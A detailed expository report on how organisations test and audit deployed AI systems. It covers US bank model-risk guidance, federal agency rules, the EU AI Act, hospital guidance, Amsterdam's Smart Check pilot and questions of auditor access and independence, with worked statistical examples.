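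Separate staff are more likely to try situations that the builders did not think of. If they lack authority, though, the organisation can launch the system even after they find a serious fault. A record of every test matters because a team can repeat a test until the system passes. Suppose a system falls just short of the standard and has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the team tests it on five fresh samples and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To detect this, an inspector needs to see a log of all five tests, not just the reported result.

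### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large organisations often divide this work among three groups, called the "three lines of defence". The first line is the unit that operates the system. In the tax office from the earlier examples, this is the department that picks returns for investigation. It runs the fraud system, monitors its outputs and is responsible for its mistakes. The second line is a separate risk function, which sets the rules for testing, reviews or repeats the department's tests, and can refuse approval. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the department and the risk function did their jobs. It reports to the board or its audit committee instead of to the managers it examines.

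Three groups may approve an accuracy figure that only one of them measured. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank's internal auditors would generally not repeat the validation of a model. They evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies. If the tax department measures accuracy on the wrong returns, the other two groups could miss the error, because the risk function may read only the department's report and the auditors may confirm only that somebody read it. The risk function can prevent this by drawing its own random sample of returns and labelling it without seeing the department's labels.

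Few small organisations can staff three separate groups. A rural hospital could borrow a reviewer from its parent health system, provided the reviewer tests the AI system on the hospital's own patients.

### How banks check their models

US banks have the most developed version of this arrangement. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing "model risk", the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. The guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, was written for statistical models such as credit scores, but other deployers could follow the same steps.

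A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough information about each to judge its risk. It ranks the models by their purpose and by how much business depends on their outputs, and tests the important ones more rigorously. The inventory also lets managers see which models nobody has tested. Some of the hospital officials who answered "don't know" in the survey described earlier may not have had an inventory.

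The bank then validates the model, normally before first using it. Validators check whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose, and look for errors and limits. SR 11-7 called for validators who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. If the bank bought the model, the vendor may refuse to share the model's code or data. The bank can still validate the model and compare its predictions with the bank's own results, and the Federal Reserve treats both as sound practice.

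Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened, a check bankers call outcomes analysis. For example, the bank might find that 130 borrowers defaulted when the model had predicted 100 defaults among 5,000 loans.

| Loans | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 4,000 | 40 | 30 |
| High-risk | 1,000 | 60 | 100 |
| All | 5,000 | 100 | 130 |

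If borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone would usually keep the total within about 20 of the prediction, so the model probably understates the risk. Raising every prediction by 30% would not fix the model, because it would then predict 52 defaults among the low-risk loans, where there were 30, and 78 among the high-risk ones, where there were 100. The validators therefore need to look at the groups separately. They also need to check whether a local shock, such as a factory closing, made many borrowers default together, because the total would then vary by chance more than the calculation assumes.

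Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the finding. Regulators call this "effective challenge", a critical analysis by people who have the expertise to understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. A junior analyst may see that the high-risk predictions are wrong, but the error can persist if the lending department is free to ignore the analyst.

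Unlike many deployers, banks get ground truth without labelling cases, because they can see which borrowers stop paying, though only for the loans they granted. A clinic that uses an AI scribe gets no such signal when a note omits an allergy. Like a bank, the clinic can keep an inventory and give authority to separate reviewers, but it has to pay for labels. The bank guidance also describes practices but reports no results, such as how often validators have stopped a bad model.

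### What US bank regulators have in force in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the guidance quoted above. A letter from Guynn, the Federal Reserve's director of supervision, lists SR 11-7 among the documents the guidance supersedes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the OCC's version of SR 11-7 and its examiners' handbook on the subject.

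The new guidance keeps the steps but puts less pressure on banks to follow them. The 2011 guidance had no size threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes, whereas the regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models. They also now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A small bank may well get a better review from a knowledgeable colleague of the developer than from an independent reviewer who doesn't understand the model. But rigour is much harder for an examiner to judge than reporting lines, which appear on an organisation chart.

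The April guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to a generative chatbot that explains the score to a customer. The regulators leave the controls for generative AI and agents to each bank's risk management, and in April they planned to request information from the public about banks' use of AI.

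Examiners have since received some help with these tools. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic AI. (Following a recent executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term does not indicate how capable a system is.) The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure instead of their sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

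Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists practices that banks may consider, including monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is good advice, since an average can hide one disastrous payment among thousands of correct ones. But the law firm also notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. A bank can therefore run a generative system without having to give the OCC an error rate measured on its own customers' cases.

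### An internal audit in five stages

A bank validates a model mainly to avoid losing money. Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, designed an internal audit that also covers harm to other people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) divides the audit into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and each stage has its own documents.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
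|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who builds the system, who is affected and how the team works | Stakeholder map; notes from interviews and field study |
| Artifact collection | Gather the team's records and look for gaps | Audit checklist; model cards, which describe a model's uses and test results; datasheets, which describe its data |
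| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and judge how likely and how severe each failure is | Results of adversarial tests; risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the findings with the principles and decide what to change, or whether to stop | Failure analysis; plan for reducing risks; design history; summary report |

The order matters because the early documents determine what the auditors test. One of the paper's invented clients, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants software that takes a picture in a photo booth when the customer smiles. If scoping identifies older customers as a group the software might fail, the auditors can check the datasheet for them. If the data contain few older faces, the auditors can photograph older people in a booth and count the smiles the software misses. An auditor who began with the overall accuracy figure might never notice a problem with this group's results.

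The auditors work inside the company, so they can interview engineers and read design documents that an outsider would struggle to get. They can also act before the company releases the product. But *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* demonstrates the method on a fictional company with hypothetical projects. This shows how the documents fit together, but not whether a real company would stop a profitable product because of them.

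The audit can also produce a lot of documentation without measuring accuracy where the system is used. An ethical review and a stakeholder map identify what could go wrong, but only the testing stage can show how often it does. If the auditors test Happy-Go-Lucky's software on studio portraits, they still won't know how it performs in a dim booth at an amusement park. A deployer that adopts the framework therefore also has to test the system on a random sample of its own cases, and repeat the test after launch.

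### Rules that require a process and rules that require a figure

Several sets of rules now direct organisations to test AI where they use it, or at least to monitor how it performs. None of the rules below requires a deployer to report an accuracy figure measured on its own cases.

| Rules | Main duty or recommendation | Accuracy figure from the place of use? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
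| US bank guidance | Banks validate models and compare predictions with outcomes | Recommended in effect, not required | In force but not enforceable; excludes generative AI |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies test and monitor high-impact AI | Not required; agencies report whether they tested | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers declare accuracy and collect performance data; deployers monitor | Not required; the declared figure comes from the developer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
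| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals check systems locally and monitor them | Not required | Issued in 2025 as voluntary guidance |

### Testing by US federal agencies

The White House budget office (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies. Its director's order M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires them to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it.

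Before launch, an agency has to run tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes". If it can't see the code, model or data, it can query the system and observe the outputs, or send test cases to the vendor and get results back. The first method is safer, because a vendor that holds the test cases can tune its system to them. The agency also writes an impact assessment that compares the AI with its existing process, using "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system has to check the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency has to keep testing and have people periodically review the system where feasible.

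These duties include most of what makes internal evaluation credible, such as separate staff, a written record and a duty to stop, but they set no minimum level of performance. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level". Each agency decides what level is appropriate, and it can support the expected benefit with qualitative analysis alone.

The reporting form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has the same weakness. Agencies answer multiple-choice questions about whether they have done pre-deployment testing, whether an independent review has taken place and whether they have a process for monitoring. They also describe the data used to train or evaluate the model. The form has no field for the number of cases tested, the error rate or the date of the test, so an agency could complete it truthfully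 without disclosing that its system was right 55% of the time. OMB forbids agencies to withhold an entry from the public to avoid embarrassment, but publishing an entry without a test result reveals little about accuracy.

The rules allow two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it each year, and the agency has to publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable. This exemption makes experiments easier, but a pilot is the best opportunity to measure accuracy before staff depend on a system.

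Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI in the 2025 inventories. Agencies classed 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Several agencies updated their inventories around the April deadline, so that share may have fallen since. A blank field doesn't prove that nobody did the test, as with the undocumented data checks at the IRS.

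The updates varied widely, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, which include helping to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Five departments had posted no update, including Homeland Security, whose agents use a face-matching app to identify people they photograph.

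Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. These changes may be correct, since a general office assistant often has little influence on anyone's rights or safety. But reclassifying a system removes all the safeguards, while a waiver removes only the ones it names and must be renewed every year. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. By contrast, agencies decided that 110 of the uses they listed were not high-impact, even though those uses fall into categories presumed to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

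Agencies justify many of these decisions by arguing that the AI output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 207 that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. Agencies kept 175 of these in the high-impact category and removed 32, more than half of them on this ground. They also added eight uses that they had not previously flagged. These figures don't suggest wholesale evasion, but the removals include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, where an error could deprive someone of their liberty.

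In August the government's personnel agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Whether that is right depends on how recruiters use the output. If they read only the top 20 of 500 ranked applications, the other 480 are in practice rejected because of their rank. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

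### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring an accuracy figure, but it places the duty on the developer. The developer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must test the system against metrics and thresholds that the developer has defined in advance. The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the developer must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use, along with foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy.

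The Act requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act does not require them to label a sample of their own cases or calculate an error rate. A hospital could therefore receive a declared AUC, watch for obvious malfunctions, and never learn that the AUC is much lower on its own patients, as it was for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan Medicine.

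Post-market monitoring could reveal such a gap. Developers have to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. A developer with 50 customers could compare accuracy across them, which no single customer can do, but only for customers that record the right answers and share them. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for breast screening, because a clinic that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence before a missed cancer is discovered.

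These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until the duties apply, a European employer that buys a hiring system has no right under these provisions to a declared accuracy figure and has to ask for one in the contract.

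### Guidance for US hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight, find out from vendors how they tested a system, check that it suits local patients, and monitor it after launch. It recommends closer monitoring for systems that affect care more directly. It also encourages hospitals to confidentially report safety events involving AI so that others can learn from them.

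This advice addresses local accuracy more directly than the EU's duties for deployers do, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum sample, common measure or pass mark. A hospital could follow it by testing 30 charts or 3,000. Its main effect may come from the Joint Commission's position, because hospital managers already prepare for the Commission's inspections, and a quality officer who wants money for a test can cite its recommendations.

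### Will an organisation report its own failures?

Critics of internal evaluation doubt that an organisation will publish, or even look for, evidence that its own system has failed. NASA's response to the April deadline gives them some support. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's updated inventory listed its monitoring procedures as still in development and its independent review as incomplete. Written records helped here because FedScoop could compare the statement with NASA's own entries.

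Amsterdam provides the best evidence on the other side. In 2021 the city began trying to detect welfare fraud with AI in a way that was also fair to applicants. Its system, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about an application to predict whether it needed further investigation. The first tests showed bias, and the city revised the system. It then piloted Smart Check on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

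The revised version had been carefully developed and corrected for bias, but the city still tested it in a live pilot, and only the pilot showed that the correction had not been enough.

The pilot's design made it easier to stop. The City of Amsterdam stated in its public register of algorithms that the pilot would run from April to July 2023 and that the city would then decide "whether this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens". Officials who wanted to continue would have had to argue that the system was an improvement, so those who wanted to stop would not have had to argue that it was bad enough to remove, as they would have without an end date.

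An enforcement employee also checked the system's label on each application, so the city could compare human judgments with the outputs. If staff checked the applications that Smart Check had cleared as carefully as the ones it had flagged, the city could find missed cases as well as false alarms. This comparison was less reliable than a silent trial because the employees could see the system's label.

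Politics probably helped too. Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the national government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. After that, a city leader had more to fear from launching an unfair system than from admitting that an experiment had failed. Most organisations face the opposite pressure, because customers and voters rarely hear about a system's errors but notice when a project is cancelled.

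Outsiders could check the city's account. In response to a public records request, Amsterdam disclosed several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. By contrast, the VA did not record the lessons when it dropped its system for finding signs of suicidal thoughts.

Cases like Amsterdam's, where an organisation tests a system and drops it after a bad result, are easier to find than cases where the organisation keeps using the system, because it has no reason to announce that it did. The known cases therefore show that internal evaluation can end a project, but not how often a bad result does so. The Toronto hospital team had an extra reason to publish its model's failed silent trial, since researchers earn credit for reporting an instructive failure and benefits offices usually don't.

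It was also easier for Amsterdam to be honest about the bias in Smart Check because the system was still a pilot. The city had spent a great deal of money on it but had not yet reorganised the department around it. If the same bias had come to light after three years of use, the city would have had to reopen old decisions and perhaps compensate people, and its lawyers might have advised against looking too closely. An organisation can keep some of the advantages of a pilot by approving each system for a fixed period, such as a year, and switching it off unless a new test on recent cases meets the written standard. This gives staff who want to keep the system a reason to get it tested.

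## External audit: independence, access and standards

People who apply for a benefit or go to a hospital can rarely tell whether an AI system got their case wrong. They also have little reason to believe an organisation that tested its own system and says such mistakes are rare. An external audit by an independent party is meant to solve both problems. The argument for requiring one rests on four premises:

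1. The system's errors harm people who cannot see them.
2. The organisation's own results are incomplete, or outsiders have no good reason to believe them.
3. An outsider can get enough access to measure accuracy.
4. The audit prevents more harm than it costs.

### Where the argument holds

An organisation harmed by its own errors has a reason to look for them without an auditor. A bank that lends to people who can't repay loses money and will want to know why. But the bank never learns which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Those applicants could complain or sue, but a rejection letter gives them no sign that the score was wrong. Harm is least likely to stay hidden with tools such as meeting transcription, where users notice most errors and are the ones harmed by them.

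An organisation's own staff know its system far better than an outside auditor does, and Amsterdam's handling of Smart Check shows that an organisation can act on bad results. But *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", a show of caution with little behind it. Even without bad faith, someone who reads two favourable internal reports can't tell which team tested once and which kept testing until the system passed.

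An auditor can often settle the doubt by rechecking a small part of the internal sample. Suppose a team reviews 1,800 random outputs and reports errors in 5% of them. The auditor rechecks a random 100 of the 1,800 and finds 15 errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so either the team missed errors or it defined them more narrowly than the auditor did.

Access helps an auditor less when there is little to inspect. Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* covers a 2022 conference of algorithm auditors in Barcelona, where Jacob Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, said that technology companies "often don't know what they're doing" and may not know whether their training data contain personal information. Missing development records make errors hard to explain, but an auditor can still count them by comparing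 the system's outputs with the right answers for a sample of cases. The main limit is whether the right answers are known. An auditor could not have worked out how many of New York's unsettled gunshot alerts were gunfire, because the police had found no evidence either way.

There is little evidence on what audits cost. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complains in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for organisations without AI expertise. Whether an audit is worth the money depends heavily on how many decisions the system affects. Suppose an auditor spends about 270 hours on an audit, labelling 500 cases at 20 minutes each and spending another 100 hours on planning and interviews. Suppose also that the audit reveals a fault, and fixing it cuts wrongful refusals from 4% of claims to 3%. At an agency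 that decides 50,000 claims a year, this would spare 500 people a year, or about one person for every half hour of audit work. At an office with 1,000 claims, the same audit would spare 10 people, or one for every 27 hours. Both calculations assume that somebody acts on the findings before the vendor replaces the model.

### Management, model and results

When an organisation says that an independent party has audited its AI, the auditor may have examined how the organisation manages AI, how the model behaves on test cases, or what happened to real cases. A system can do well on the first two and badly on the third.

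A hypothetical city housing office receives 10,000 repair requests a month, about 500 of them urgent, such as gas leaks. An AI system flags the urgent ones for clerks, and the office aims to act on 90% of them the same day.

The office passes an audit of its management, in which the auditor finds a written AI policy, a named manager responsible for the system, a risk assessment and minutes of quarterly reviews. It also passes a second audit, in which a different auditor tests the model on 1,000 typed requests. The model flags 184 of the 200 urgent requests, a sensitivity of 92%, and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800.

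A third auditor samples live requests, including ones the system did not flag, and has building engineers decide which were urgent. The results below are scaled up from the sample to a full month.

| | Typed requests | Voicemails | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Flagged by the system | 276 | 110 | 386 |
| Acted on the same day | 248 | 99 | 347 |
| Share acted on the same day | 83% | 50% | 69% |

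The test set contained no voicemails. Software transcribes them, often badly, and the model catches only 55% of the urgent ones. The system also raises about 475 false alarms a month, and clerks who have grown used to them dismiss one in ten of the correct flags. As a result, 153 urgent requests a month wait at least until the next day, compared with the 40 expected from a sensitivity of 92%. The first two auditors did their work correctly, but neither looked at what happened to tenants.

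### What each level of access can show

An auditor can make only the accuracy claims that its access supports.

| What the auditor can use | Claim about accuracy it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as published decisions | The system made these particular errors | How often it makes them |
| Query access, to submit cases and read the outputs | Accuracy on the auditor's own cases | Whether the deployer's cases and settings are similar |
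| Logs of live cases | How often the system flags cases, and how often staff override it | Whether the outputs are right |
| Logs with labelled outcomes | Sensitivity, positive predictive value or error rate in use | Why the errors happen, and whether the labels are right |
| Labelled logs, plus interviews and observation of staff | Accuracy of the whole procedure, with likely causes of error | Harm that appears later or elsewhere |

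Resaro's *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System for Chest X-ray* shows how a tester can evaluate a system using suitable cases of its own. Resaro tested a system for sorting chest X-rays on real images close to those in routine use, and compared it with working radiologists. Resaro also degraded images in ways that medical professionals had confirmed were typical. Such a test supports a claim about accuracy on similar images, but a hospital would still need to find out how its own staff respond to the outputs.

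Vadlamani and colleagues classify access by how much of a system's inner workings the auditor can see. In their scheme, outside researchers and users usually have "black-box" access, seeing only inputs and outputs. Trusted third-party auditors have "grey-box" access, which adds some documentation and controlled testing. Internal teams have "white-box" access to the model and its training. Regulators can have grey-box or white-box access.

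More access of this kind helps an auditor explain a fault, but it doesn't necessarily help them measure accuracy in use. An auditor who had the housing system's full code but no voicemails would miss the main problem. The logs and the engineers' labels would be enough to find it, even without the code.

Interviews matter because many errors arise after the model has produced its output. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, said in Barcelona that most of the risk the firm finds is where the algorithm interacts with a person. Logs from the housing office would show that clerks dismiss correct flags, but an auditor would have to talk to the clerks to learn that false alarms had worn them out. Staff may describe the official procedure instead of what they do, so the auditor should compare their answers with the logs.

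Live cases often contain personal data. To protect it, the deployer can remove names and have the auditor work on the deployer's computers. But removing names can hide the most important errors. Without names or another identifier, an auditor cannot connect a mammogram read as clear with a cancer that another hospital finds a year later. The deployer could link the records before removing the names, and the auditor could check a small sample of the links under stricter rules.

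**Trade secrets.** A vendor has a good reason to hide its code from competitors, but a much weaker one to hide how often its product is wrong. Public buyers can require access to information in the contract. According to Computer Weekly, officials in New South Wales, Australia, could not inspect a welfare decision because the AI system's supplier claimed intellectual property rights. The state then added a provision to its tenders, and the company had to hand over the information.

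### When the audited party picks the auditor

Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) distinguishes outside firms under contract to the developer or deployer from independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. The auditors with the best access are often the least independent. A contracted firm can get logs and interviews because its client wants the audit, but it may lose that client by reporting a bad result. University researchers don't face that risk, but they often can't get the logs or interviews.

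A contracted auditor can produce a flattering result without falsifying anything, for example by excluding the housing office's voicemails from the audit or counting disputed cases as correct. A client that can choose its auditor will tend to prefer one that makes such decisions. If the client also controls publication, it can commission several audits and release only the most favorable.

A public body could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them a fixed fee from a levy on the industry. It could also require organisations to register each audit before it begins, so that they can't hide an unfavourable one. But an auditor picked at random may know less about housing repairs than a specialist the office would have chosen. Where the audited party chooses its own auditor, outsiders need to see the sampling method and the definition of an error, since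 these are where an auditor can most easily be lenient.

### Auditing how an organisation manages AI

In June 2021 GAO published a framework for auditing AI in federal agencies and other organisations. It drew on 34 interviews and a forum of 23 experts. The framework has 31 practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, GAO lists questions and the steps an auditor should take to answer them.

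GAO recommends that organisations decide how much drift they will accept, check that outputs suit the operating context, and set conditions for retiring a system or extending it to new places. Its experts also wanted outside assessors to receive test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code.

Most of the audit steps consist of collecting and reviewing documents and interviewing people. GAO tells auditors to check the accuracy of individual components by running test cases through them, but for the system as a whole, auditors mainly judge whether the organisation's own tests were good enough. An auditor at the housing office might well ask whether anyone had tested voicemails, but could follow every step without labelling any repair requests.

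The framework is guidance that agencies can ignore. In *Veterans Affairs*, testimony to Congress, Harris (2025) was still recommending it to a department whose listed uses of AI had grown from 40 to 229 in a year. When GAO does the audit, taxpayers fund it, the agency doesn't choose the auditor, and GAO normally publishes the report.

Private organisations more often seek a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its AI. Its companion, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that award the certificates and is meant to make their audits consistent and credible (ISO, 2025). IEC, which publishes both standards jointly with ISO, classes the certification as a third-party assessment (IEC, 2025).

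ISO/IEC 42006 has clauses on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence and surveillance after certification. According to ISO's contents list, 14 of its 31 pages deal with how long an audit should take. That guidance should make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering a quick inspection.

The organisation usually chooses and pays the certifier. Customers see the certificate but rarely the full audit report. The certificate indicates that the organisation manages its AI in an orderly way, but it gives no error rate for any product. The housing office could hold a valid certificate while 153 urgent requests a month went unanswered until the next day or later.

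### Assessing a product before sale in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, developers have to show that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before they sell it, but for most stand-alone systems they do the assessment themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* contains the original rules, which the amending regulation of July 2026 partly changed. Developers of systems for hiring, education or credit use a procedure called "internal control", without an outside assessor. They verify their own quality management and examine their own technical documents, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* explains. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by that product's law, which may involve an outside body.

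Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main stand-alone systems for which the Act can require an outside assessment. A developer that fully applies the official technical standards may either assess the system itself, which the Act calls "internal control", or use a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. If there are no such standards, and no officially adopted specifications in their place, the developer must use a notified body.

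The EU postponed the high-risk rules largely because the standards weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). If the standards are finished before the rules take effect, the delay will have made it easier for developers of biometric systems to avoid an outside assessment. Cooley also notes that models lawfully on sale before the deadline can stay on the market without meeting the new duties, provided their design does not change significantly.

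The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets notified bodies examine the training and test data, demand more tests and, if the developer's tests don't satisfy them, run their own. They can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed, and subject to the law on trade secrets. After certification, they carry out periodic audits and may test the system again.

The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another, making it harder to shop around. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Reports from the periodic audits go to the developer. The procedure doesn't require anyone to measure accuracy on a deployer's live cases, so an assessor could test a face-matching system thoroughly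 without using any images from the cameras of the police force that buys it.

### Who sets the criteria, and how often

Audit criteria can go out of date quickly. Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, image input and image generation in less than a year. Developers may also learn the questions in a fixed test, deliberately or not, and their systems will then score better on the test than in use.

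Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to write and keep revising the standards for auditors. They want auditors to examine the finished product, how developers build it, and whether the organisation takes safety seriously. They draw on practices in other industries. The US aviation regulator asks employees about safety culture, the drug regulator publishes inspection results, and financial auditors see a company's confidential records without making them public. Manheim and colleagues are concerned more with the ethical and safety risks of AI, including those of the most advanced models, than with error rates in a hospital or housing office. The board's rules would determine who pays for and chooses auditors, and whether auditors must measure accuracy in use.

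Such a board could come under the influence of the industry whose audits it shapes. Manheim and colleagues themselves mention this danger in drug regulation. Some decisions also don't belong with technical experts. At the Barcelona conference, Michael Veale, who studies digital rights, warned against leaving social and political choices to standards bodies. A board can require the housing office to state how many needless call-outs it would accept to avoid one missed gas leak, but the city should decide the number. Brown worried that auditors with a standard checklist would stop asking difficult questions.

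A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows how much an audit's findings can depend on the criterion it uses. Vadlamani and colleagues recount how the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, while the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people reoffend in the first group and 250 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 70% of those who reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 30% of the people who do not reoffend in the first group, but 10% in the second.

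| | Group with 500 reoffenders | Group with 250 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 75 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 30% | 10% |

An auditor who checks how often flags are right will find the tool equally accurate for both groups, but one who checks how often people who don't reoffend are flagged will find the rate three times as high in the first group. More data wouldn't determine which criterion to use, so somebody has to choose one before the audit and explain the choice.

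Once the criterion exists, Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as continuous statistical monitoring of whether a system stays within its limits. Suppose the housing system may miss at most 10% of urgent requests. An auditor finds 8 misses among 50 randomly sampled urgent requests, or 16%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 29%, so the auditor can't yet say that the system has broken the limit. If the sample grows to 200 with 32 misses, the range narrows to 12% to 22%, and the auditor can say that it has. Repeated checks also have to allow for false alarms, as the hospital's rule for pausing its discharge summaries does.

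This method would measure accuracy in use directly, as long as somebody keeps supplying true answers. Vadlamani and colleagues offer it as a research direction. The method doesn't determine who pays, who chooses the auditor or what they publish, so an internal team could use it just as well as a regulator.

### Singapore's pilot with outside testers

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's digital regulator, began by having outsiders test AI applications and is using the experience to develop standards. It launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May it had paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries.

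The applications had to be in use or intended for use, and an organisation could not test an application it had built or deployed. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the tests had to cover the whole application, not just its underlying model, and process compliance was out of scope.

Most deployers were interested in accuracy, among other risks. Participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content, and none had suitable test data ready. In one case, a testing start-up examined a health assistant run by the technology agency Synapxe. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) reports that fixed test sets did not capture how much real applications depend on context. Most participants used human reviewers or another AI model to judge outputs, and many warned that AI judgements need careful checking against human ones.

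AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes a test at Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital. The hospital had built an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to a US guideline. The hospital hoped eventually to use it without a person checking every summary.

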